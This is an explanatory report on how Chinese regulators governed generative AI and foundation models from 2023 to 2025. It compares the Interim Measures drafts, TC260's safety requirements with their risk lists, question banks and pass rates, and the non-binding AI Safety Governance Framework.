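# Foundation models and catastrophic AI risks in Chinese state governance documents, 2023 to 2025

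## Who writes China's AI rules and how binding each kind of document is

China governs artificial intelligence through a mixture of binding rules, technical standards and non-binding guidance. Most of these documents come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, or from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee under the CAC's guidance. In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public. TC260 followed with detailed safety requirements for those services. In September 2024 it also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a much broader guidance document that covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, among other subjects. New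 editions of the framework came out in 2025 and 2026.

Regulators can order a provider that breaks the Interim Measures to suspend its service, but a developer faces no penalty for ignoring the Framework. Most of the material on large-scale danger is in the Framework, so readers who don't know how Chinese documents are ranked will easily mistake its warnings for binding rules.

### The CAC, TC260 and CNCERT

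The CAC belongs to the Communist Party at least as much as to the state. It began in May 2011 as an office under the State Council, China's cabinet, responsible for cleaning up the internet and managing online news and government propaganda (DigiChina, *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator*, 2022). In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a Party leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the State Council put it in charge of online content. After a reorganisation in 2018, the State Council described it as "a single institution with two nameplates" and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Three statutes, on cybersecurity (2016), data security (2021) and personal information (2021), have widened its powers well beyond content. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control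 of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules to date.

TC260 drafts China's national cybersecurity standards, including most of its standards on AI safety. The committee answers to the CAC, the Standardization Administration of China and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The CAC probably has the most influence of the three, since one of its deputy directors, Wang Jingtao, chaired the committee in December 2024 and still did in March 2026, according to an agenda published by SESEC (2026). The drafters come from a much wider range of organisations, including companies that have to meet the requirements. More than 900 experts from over 300 organisations attended TC260's meeting in Haikou in December 2024, and the drafters of its 2025 standard on generative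 AI included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

The third body is CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which Sheehan and Singer also place under the CAC. It normally handles network security incidents, but it also helped to write the 2024 and 2025 requirements for generative AI services, and it organised the drafting of the Framework's second edition, according to the CAC announcement translated by Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For the third edition, which TC260 again published, the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technology centre among the drafters, but not CNCERT.

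### From law to framework

Two statutes set most of the ranking of these documents. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), laws rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above rules issued by individual departments. The *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), available in English from SESEC, separates mandatory national standards from recommended ones. Neither statute ranks the technical documents and frameworks that TC260 publishes in its own name.

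| Kind of document | Who issues it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The penalties in the law, up to criminal punishment |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or similar body, alone or with others | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; heavier penalties under the laws behind the rule |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body with its authority | A ban on selling or supplying the product or service; civil liability and penalties |
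| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardisation administration | No penalty for simply not adopting it, but possible trouble with registration |
| TC260 technical document or practice guide | TC260 | No penalty of its own; possible trouble with registration if regulators rely on it |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | Nothing |

China passed no general AI law between 2023 and 2025, so the CAC bases its AI rules on older statutes. Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council decision, and without such a basis it cannot add to anyone's obligations. One such rule, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text from AGORA), opens with a list of four parent statutes, and penalties under those statutes apply first. Where they set no penalty, regulators may warn a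 provider, circulate a criticism or order a correction, and they may order the service to stop if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

Lawyers have had some doubt about whether the CAC can make departmental rules, because it sits outside the State Council. DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that the personal information law refers to "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes normally refer to departmental rules. An amendment of March 2023 probably settled the matter by opening rule-making to other bodies "prescribed by law". NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity, and that description nearly fits the CAC too. The question matters little for the Interim Measures, because six other agencies also signed them, including the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information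 Technology, and ministries have a clear power to make rules.

Two earlier sets of CAC-led rules, both from 2022, covered recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media such as deepfakes. The rules on recommendation algorithms created the algorithm registry, and the Interim Measures require providers to follow the same registration procedure if their services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, providers must complete this registration with the CAC, known as filing, before a public launch. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng (2024) noted that developers must carry out their own safety assessments when they file, and that regulators could plausibly ask them to add tests of whether their models help with biological weapons. Regulators had not done so when Ng spoke.

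Filing also explains why the voluntary documents matter. The law only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards, though a company that publicly declares that it follows one becomes liable for meeting it. But *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, says in its introduction that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that needs a filing would be unwise to treat it as optional. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far regulators can hold companies to the stricter clauses, given the fierce competition and quick turnover of models in China.

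That standard's predecessor, TC260-003 of February 2024, had even less formal standing. It is a technical document, a type that *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes as an interim "quasi-standard" for fields that have no national standard yet. It still called for providers to carry out its safety assessment and submit the report when they filed, and by October 2024, according to Ng, the self-assessments largely followed it. TC260 also publishes practice guides, which offer practical advice and, like technical documents, carry no GB number.

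The Framework formally ranks no lower than TC260-003, since the CAC's announcement of the second edition also called it a TC260 technical document. Unlike TC260-003, it is not tied to filing, so a company loses nothing by disregarding it. Its influence comes through later documents. Within four months of the first edition, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. So far, mandatory standard-setting has addressed a different problem. SESEC reported, while TC260 was still working on China's first mandatory AI standard, that it concerns the labelling of AI-generated content.

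### One word for safety and security

English-language writers on AI usually distinguish safety, the prevention of accidents, from security, the prevention of deliberate abuse or sabotage. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), which translators render inconsistently. TC260's own English title for its 2024 requirements (TC260-003) uses "security", as does SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements for Generative*. CSET translated the same text as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), reasoning that it deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The Framework's official English title is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but a few months later SESEC called the same document the "AI Security Governance Framework". Similarly, "security assessments" in the usual English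 version of the Interim Measures and "safety assessments" in CSET's version of TC260-003 both translate *anquan pinggu* (安全评估).

Chinese AI "safety standards" mostly cover censorship, privacy and copyright, which all fall under *anquan*, the word translated as "safety". English readers who know the phrase from AI research may expect tests for dangerous abilities or for models that resist correction. TC260's 2024 requirements list 31 safety risks in training data and output, 29 of which the committee calls "illegal and unhealthy information". A Chinese model can pass this kind of safety assessment without being checked for whether it could help build a weapon.

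### Foundation models, catastrophic risk and loss of control

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others adapt or build on for many uses. TC260 defined the term (*jichu moxing*, 基础模型) similarly in 2024, as a deep neural network that learns from large amounts of data "for general goals" and suits many kinds of downstream task. The 2025 standard dropped the definition, but the term is still in use, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a variant, *jichu da moxing* (基础大模型), "large foundation model". The Interim Measures do not define foundation models and mention them only once, to require that they come from lawful sources. The binding duties fall on whoever provides a service to the public, so the Interim Measures do not cover a laboratory that trains a foundation model but offers nothing to the public.

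China does not regulate general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, as a separate category. The European Union's AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models, while China's Interim Measures define generative AI by its ability to produce text, images, audio, video or other content, and their scope depends on who can use the service. Two groups of Chinese scholars suggested special requirements for systems above a certain size in their own drafts of an AI law, as Ng reported. The literal Chinese equivalent of "general-purpose AI", *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), often means artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the full range of human abilities. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba's *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a consultation draft on global AI governance, gives the term as a synonym for "strong AI".

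An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or modify it. Chinese documents normally use the looser term "open-source" (*kaiyuan*, 开源) for these models, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large-scale harm, mainly through weapons misuse, severe cyberattack or loss of control. It is more an analysts' term than a Chinese legal one, and other writers prefer "frontier" or "extreme" risk. TC260 has used several labels. In 2024 it asked providers to pay attention to the "long-term risks" of generative AI, and in the preface to Framework 3.0 it warned of safety risks that are disruptive, cross-domain and global (颠覆性、跨域性、全球性). Searching the documents for one phrase would therefore miss much of the relevant material.

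Loss of control has a settled Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), which appears in the title of one of Framework 3.0's governing principles. It means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The English phrase also has a second use. Framework 2.0, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" refers to the knowledge, which could reach terrorists through an AI system that is working as its makers intended.

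### The documents by date

TC260 has released each edition of the Framework during China's annual cybersecurity week in September. The main documents are these:

- **July 2023:** Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a departmental rule from the CAC and six other agencies, in force since 15 August 2023.
- **29 February 2024:** TC260-003, the safety requirements for generative AI services in their first form, a technical document.
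- **9 September 2024:** AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0.
- **January 2025:** draft AI Safety Standards System 1.0, TC260's plan of standards to implement the Framework.
- **25 April 2025:** GB/T 45654-2025, the safety requirements as a recommended national standard, in force since 1 November 2025.
- **15 September 2025:** AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.
- **14 September 2026:** AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.

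## The 2023 measures on generative AI services

The Interim Measures began as a much stricter draft, which the CAC published alone on 11 April 2023, just over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public had until 10 May to comment. The CAC approved a revised version on 23 May, according to the official Chinese text of the order, and published it in July, co-signed by six other agencies.

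The 2022 deep synthesis rules already covered most generative AI technology. But they mainly targeted deepfakes, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), and the CAC finished them five days before ChatGPT came out. The CAC soon decided that chatbots needed their own rules.

### From the April draft to the July text

Cai Peng (2023), in a comparison for the law firm Zhong Lun, printed the two Chinese versions side by side. These are the changes that most affect who must comply, and with what:

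| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Art. 2: using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China; research and internal use excluded |
| Training data | Art. 7: "ensure" that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: take effective measures to improve these qualities |
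| Output | Art. 4: must be true and accurate | Art. 4: take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Assessment and filing | Art. 6: every service for the public | Art. 17: only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful output | Art. 15: filter it, and retrain within three months to stop it recurring | Art. 14: stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
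| Misuse by users | Art. 19: suspend or end the service; malicious software is one example | Art. 14: warn, restrict, suspend or end the service; keep records and report; no examples |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Art. 20: warnings and corrections, then suspension or termination with a fine | Art. 21: warnings and corrections, then suspension |

The change to Article 2 has attracted the most attention, but its significance is easy to exaggerate. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, translated the draft as covering "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, services to the public. On that reading, a university laboratory would have had to comply. In DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert comments on the draft, Toner called this scope odd because it contradicted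 the later articles, which all addressed only providers of products and services.

Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, considered the translation misleading. They read the Chinese sentence as applying the rules only to developers who also served the public, and the Chinese wording supports this reading. The draft therefore probably already limited the rules to services for the mainland public, and the July text mostly removed the doubt about that limit.

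The draft and the final text differ most clearly in their use of one verb, *yanfa* (研发), "to research and develop". The draft included it in the sentence that set the scope. Article 2 of the final text uses it only in a new exclusion, for companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the mainland public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, expected the exclusion to lighten the burden on model development considerably and to reassure companies that wanted generative AI for their own staff.

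The exclusion covers a model of any size and ability for as long as the company keeps it in-house, although the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply. Once the company opens a service to the public, Articles 7 and 8 apply to how it trains the model. They require lawful sources of data, a proper basis for using personal information, and clear rules and spot checks for the people who label data. A developer that hopes to launch a product has good reason to follow these articles from the beginning.

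Other changes lowered the standard for providers. The draft required them to guarantee the quality of their training data, while the final text only requires them to take effective steps to improve it. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) describes this as a shift from a duty about results to a duty about conduct. *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) compares the new standard to negligence, under which a company is at fault only if it fails to take proper care.

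Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text from the open internet, and nobody can verify all of it. Toner had predicted that the draft's wording would make it hard for Chinese groups to assemble enough data to keep up with foreign competitors. The final version avoids that problem, but it does not specify how much improvement is enough.

The three-month rule was also hard on developers. Under the draft, a provider that found prohibited output had to block it and, within three months, stop the model from producing such content again, through retraining or similar methods. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* points out that this would have forced companies to adjust models outside their normal development cycles and to keep supporting old ones. The final text removes only the deadline, and still lists further training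 among the ways to correct a model. It also adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

The CAC dropped several smaller requirements at the same time. Providers no longer have to demand users' real identities under these rules, although Duan and colleagues warn that other rules may still require it. The CAC also removed a ban on profiling users based on what they type.

### Who counts as a provider

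Article 22 defines generative AI technology only by the kind of content a model can produce. Computing power and capability don't matter, so a simple image generator and the largest language model are in the same category. The draft definition also listed computer code, which the final text omits. Coding tools probably still qualify, because the lists of content in Articles 2 and 22 are open-ended.

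The measures define a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide services, including through a programming interface (API). An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive the output. A company can therefore be a provider without its own chatbot or app.

However, the definition is slightly circular. Article 2 defines "generative AI services" as services offered to the mainland public, so an API makes its owner a provider only if the service reaches the public in some sense. Neither article explains whether business customers are part of "the public". Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, had raised the same question in DigiChina's collection about the draft, and the final text answers it only in part.

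Providers have heavy responsibilities for content. The draft made them answerable as the producer of everything their models generated, including through an API. Toner objected that this would make a model developer liable for a client's decisions about how to design an app or restrict its users. Article 9 of the final text instead treats providers as "producers of online information content", a category from 2019 CAC rules. Sun and Zeng doubt that this clarifies much, because the 2019 category covers people who create or publish content themselves, while a model generates content when a user asks for it. The Interim Measures also do not divide obligations between the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it. Asia Society notes that both count as providers, so the stronger party can use a contract to shift its obligations to the other.

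### The route to a public launch

A company that offers a service to the public must first determine whether it has "public opinion properties" or "the capacity for social mobilisation". The Interim Measures define neither phrase. Both come from earlier rules on online services, which the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued and which have been in force since 30 November 2018, according to Sabio, in *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, took the phrases to mean services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

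The draft required every generative AI service for the public to go through assessment and filing. Sun and Zeng reported that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to services that can actually influence public opinion or mobilize the public, and Article 17 of the final measures does so. A tool that only sharpens photographs could plausibly be exempt, but the provider of a general chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people would struggle to argue that it has no influence on opinion.

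If the service qualifies, the provider carries out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". The 2018 rules required companies to assess themselves when they launched such a service or expanded what it could do, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) explains. Lawyers cited by Zhang found that the process for generative AI takes considerable time and requires much more detail than the older assessments of online services. The Interim Measures don't include test questions or a pass mark, but TC260 supplied both the following year.

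The provider must also file its algorithm with the CAC's registry. According to Sheehan, it submits a report on its own security assessment and information on how it trained and uses the algorithm, including the datasets. If the registration succeeds, the CAC publishes a limited version of the filing. The provider must then update the filing when the information changes and cancel it when the service ends.

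The draft required companies to complete the assessment and filing "before" offering a service to the public, but Article 17 of the Interim Measures omits that word. Practice has been stricter than the text. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had to file or some did so as a precaution.

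Lawyers disagree about whether to call this filing requirement a licensing requirement. Zhang does, and describes it as the first in the world for generative AI services. Duan and colleagues observe that no law makes these services as such subject to an administrative licence. They are formally right, and Article 23 deals with licences separately. But a company that can't launch its service until the regulator accepts its filing is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence.

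Supervision continues after a service launches. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain their labelling rules, how their algorithms work, and the sources, scale and types of their training data. They must also give "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng take this to mean handing over the data and algorithms themselves. The wording allows regulators to ask for them, but it doesn't clearly require providers to hand them over in every inspection.

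A provider that skips the assessment or the filing faces the general penalties in Article 21, since Article 17 sets none. The draft would have allowed regulators to end a service and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, then about US$1,450 to US$14,500. In the final text, the most severe penalty is suspension of the service, apart from any penalties under other laws.

Article 20 lets the CAC ask other bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. A Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own product for the public must also comply, and Duan and colleagues expect regulators to punish that company directly if it doesn't.

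The authorities restricted access to chatbots before they had these powers. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, according to Zhang. Shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. The authorities' control over app stores and large platforms probably matters more to a developer than the modest penalties in Article 21.

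### One model, four uses

Article 2 plainly applies to a Chinese company that offers its language model as a website chatbot to anyone in mainland China. The company's location makes no difference, and Sun and Zeng conclude that the rules also cover a foreign provider if the mainland public can use its service. It is less clear whether the rules cover services for limited groups. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*, expect the exclusion to help companies that are still testing a product. That makes sense for a trial among employees, but an open trial with thousands of outside users looks very much like a service to the public.

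A model used only as an internal tool falls outside the Interim Measures. An expert opinion on the CAC's official WeChat account, cited by Sun and Zeng, supports this reading. The boundary is still not entirely clear. A bank is presumably exempt if its staff use the model to draft letters, but not if customers can put questions to it on the bank's website.

Selling access through an API is the hardest case. The opinion on WeChat also favours excluding the supply of generative AI from one organisation to another, so a manufacturer could probably buy access for its engineers without making the seller a provider. A customer that uses the API to run a public chatbot is certainly a provider. The model's developer may be one too, because Article 22 mentions programming interfaces. Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* found it unclear whether a model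 developer or the specialised company it works with must carry out the assessment and the filing. Even a seller outside the Interim Measures may have duties under the deep synthesis rules, which apply whether the recipient is a business, an individual or the general public.

Finally, the company might post the model's weights online for anyone to download. The Interim Measures do not mention open-source or open-weight models, and Asia Society calls the lack of specific guidance a notable gap. A regulator could argue that the Measures apply because the whole mainland public can download the weights for free. The developer could answer that a file is not a service, since it generates nothing until somebody runs it. The developer's argument fits the wording of Article 2 better, but the text doesn't exclude the regulator's.

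Anyone who downloads an open model's weights and runs them as a public chatbot becomes a provider, and is then responsible for training data that somebody else chose. Sun and Zeng noted when the draft came out that open models often come without a full account of their data, after a series of contributors has modified them. The final text softened providers' duties, which reduces this difficulty, but an inspector can still ask where the data came from. Regulators can suspend the chatbot, but this does not affect copies of the model on other people's computers.

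### The harms in the text

Article 4 of the Interim Measures lists most of the harms they address. It prohibits content that incites subversion of the state or the overturning of the socialist system, threatens national security, damages the nation's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism, extremism, or ethnic hatred, as well as violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. It also covers discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, unfair competition, harm to people's physical or mental health, and violations of privacy and reputation. Later articles add the misuse of personal data and the risk of children becoming addicted to these services.

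None of the 24 articles mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The nearest reference is to content that advocates terrorism, which is a different problem from technical help with building a bomb. A provider that discovered its model giving such help would have to act, because Article 14 covers any illegal activity and Article 4 forbids endangering others. But these duties depend on the provider noticing, and the measures do not require a developer to find out beforehand whether its model can assist with weapons.

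The draft briefly addressed cyberattacks. Article 19 listed "writing malicious software", along with spam and online hype, as an example of misuse for which a user should lose access to the service. The CAC removed the example when it merged that article with the one on unlawful output. The removal was probably part of a wider tidying, since the final article also drops breaches of commercial and social ethics. Its general wording on illegal activity still covers users who write malware for a crime, but the final text does not explicitly mention how a model could help an attacker.

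The measures do not address loss of control of AI systems. Article 13 requires "safe, stable, and sustained" services, but its purpose is to let users keep using them normally. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service, which assumes that the company can switch it off.

The CAC's official questions and answers on the final text list false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as the problems behind the rules. The same document cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to take the development of general-purpose AI seriously, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. So the leadership was already thinking about more general systems and their dangers, but the measures that followed dealt with much more familiar harms.

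### Why the rules ended up so narrow

Many commentators attribute the final text to the government's wish to help its AI industry, and Zhang makes the fullest case for this. A campaign against large technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than US$1 trillion off their market value, youth unemployment passed 20 per cent in June 2023, and American export controls were limiting China's access to advanced chips. Zhang also quotes a Chinese legal scholar's remark that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". Three of the agencies that signed the measures with the CAC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, are responsible for promoting AI. Unlike the draft, the final text cites the law on scientific and technological progress as one of its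 legal bases and includes articles on innovation and shared computing resources.

Companies also lobbied for changes. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the firms whose input seems to have shaped the revision. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Zhang infers from the differences between the two versions that the CAC and the other agencies bargained hard. The CAC approved its revised text only 13 days after the comment period closed. The public record doesn't show which agency or company asked for which change.

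The other explanation is the CAC's history of regulating online content. Zhang counts more than 30 earlier pieces of regulation on such content, and the CAC had been writing security assessments into its rules since 2017. The algorithm registry has similar origins. Sheehan traces the rules that created it to a 2017 Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, where algorithms rather than editors decided what people read. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University wrote in DigiChina's collection that the CAC had issued very similar rules for every kind of online content since 2014.

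The CAC dropped the draft's deadline, fines and demand for accurate data. It kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values", and it kept prior assessment only for services that could influence public opinion. Asia Society contrasts this with the treatment of discrimination, which the Interim Measures also prohibit but let providers police through internal checks.

Support for industry explains the differences between the April draft and the July measures well, but the CAC's background better explains the focus on services to the public. That focus was probably in the draft from the start, when the CAC was working alone, and a regulator concerned mainly with what the public reads has little reason to look at a model the public can't use. The CAC's background also explains most of the silence on catastrophic risk, because apart from one mention of malicious software, the draft contained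 nothing on the subject for industry to remove.

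## The safety requirements for generative AI services, 2024 and 2025

TC260 published its first draft of the tests for the security assessment on 11 October 2023, about two months after the Interim Measures took effect. It issued the final technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024, and then began turning it into a recommended national standard. A draft of the standard was released for comment on 17 May 2024. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is dated 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025.

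All four versions are mainly about content that is politically unacceptable, discriminatory or harmful to other people's rights. Only TC260-003 mentions AI that can deceive people or copy itself, or the use of AI to make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It does so in one sentence, which TC260 left out of the next draft less than three months later.

### Four versions of one document

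CSET has translated every version. The October 2023 draft is CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), and the May 2024 draft has almost the same English name, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). These are the differences that matter most to a developer of foundation models:

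| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, self-replication, malware, biological and chemical weapons | Absent | One sentence in chapter 4 | Absent | Absent |
| Foundation models from third parties | No research and development on an unfiled model | Services must use a filed model | No rule | No rule |
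| Supply of chips, software and computing power | Absent | Provider must assess it | Provider must assess it | Absent |
| List of 31 risks | Binding part of the text | Binding part of the text | For reference | For reference |
| 90 per cent pass rate for output | Requirement | Requirement | For reference | Requirement |
| Languages in the question banks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Every language the service supports |
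| Models on users' devices | Absent | Absent | Absent | Separate rules |
| Link to filing | Assess every clause before filing | Submit the assessment report when filing | Not mentioned | Introduction only |

("Binding" here means binding on anyone who claims to follow the document, since none of the four is law.)

The October draft was the strictest in several ways. It prohibited any "erroneous content" in a model's answers and required providers to file again after an important update. TC260-003 requires providers only to take technical measures to reduce errors and to conduct a new in-house assessment after an update.

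It also turned the minimum sizes of the question banks and keyword lists into recommendations, a change that is easy to miss in English. The Chinese original, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), uses the verb *ying* (应, "shall") for requirements and *yi* (宜, "should") for recommendations. A provider that misses a recommended figure can still be found fully compliant.

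In May 2024 TC260 moved the list of risks and the whole test procedure into appendices "for reference". They stayed there in the final version, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), 2025), whose Chinese text labels both appendices as informative (资料性). The 90 per cent pass rate returned to the main text as a requirement, but the other pass marks did not. Companies formally have more freedom over how they test than they had in 2024, but the appendix on testing has grown so much that an assessor will probably follow it. For each clause it explains which records to inspect, what they should contain and when to judge the provider compliant.

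### The 31 risks

The list of risks has hardly changed since October 2023. It has five categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, false and harmful information, anything else that laws and regulations prohibit |
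| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other grounds |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, monopoly and unfair competition, other violations |
| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other rights |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content, and content too unreliable to help the user |

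The first category closely follows Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The last category applies to services such as medical information, psychological counselling and automatic control, where a wrong answer can do more damage than in ordinary conversation.

The categories are broad, so a lot depends on the questions a provider writes for them. China Media Project examined sample questions published in 2024 as a supplement to the standard. An important participant in drafting the standard had helped write them. Some questions test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power, or academic research and public art as potential forms of terrorism and extremism. Others present Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

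China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, which the sample questions place under "undermining national unity". Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about the government's work for ethnic groups and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Three models and a handful of questions are too few to show how the whole industry behaves, but the stock replies are what one would expect if developers train their models against questions like these.

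None of the 31 risks is about dangerous technical knowledge, and the item on terrorism is about promoting it, as in the Interim Measures. A provider could put questions about weapons under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", or under the catch-all item on content that other laws prohibit, but it can also cover all 31 risks without them.

### How the tests work

The procedure begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider samples its content. If more than 5 per cent is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it falls under one of the 29 risks in the first four categories, the provider must not use the source. The provider checks the data again after collection, and then filters everything it has kept.

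For the assessment, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96 per cent must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks a random sample of at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. The 2025 version requires both checks for each type of data, so the provider of a model trained on text and images must manually check at least 4,000 items of each.

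The software uses a keyword library and a classification model. The library has at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 terms, and the provider chooses how to distribute the rest. The provider should update the library every week. The classification model is a separate machine-learning system that sorts content by risk and has to cover all 31 risks.

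The provider also builds three banks of test questions, which it should update every month:

- **Output bank:** at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories and at least 20 for each of the other 14.
- **Questions to refuse:** at least 500, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks.
- **Questions to answer:** at least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, and on gender, age, occupation and health.

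TC260-003 requires the provider to check the model's answers by human review, by keywords and by a classification model. For each check, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the output bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The 2025 version combines the two automated checks into one.

Ten per cent is a high failure rate for a censorship test. But TC260 defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Commercial chatbots normally have further filters between the model and the user, so the public should see far fewer of these failures.

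For the refusal tests, the provider takes at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. The limit doesn't guarantee useful answers, since a stock reply like the one China Media Project received may not count as a refusal.

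Besides these tests, an assessor using TC260-003 judges each clause in chapters 5 to 8 separately. The clauses cover matters from copyright to the protection of children. One requires providers to act against users who enter prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their access. From May 2024, the drafts let providers set and announce their own limits.

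### A model that passes

Suppose a company has trained a text-only chatbot on 50 million documents and assesses it under TC260-003, using the smallest permitted samples. The pass marks below come from TC260-003, but the results are invented.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, human check | 4,000 documents | At most 160 with a listed risk | 110 (97.25% clean) |
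| Training data, automated check | 5 million documents | At most 100,000 with a listed risk | 60,000 (98.8% clean) |
| Answers, human check | 1,000 questions | At most 100 bad answers | 70 (93% acceptable) |
| Answers, keyword check | 1,000 questions | At most 100 bad answers | 40 (96% acceptable) |
| Answers, classification model | 1,000 questions | At most 100 bad answers | 85 (91.5% acceptable) |
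| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 285 refusals | 288 (96% refused) |
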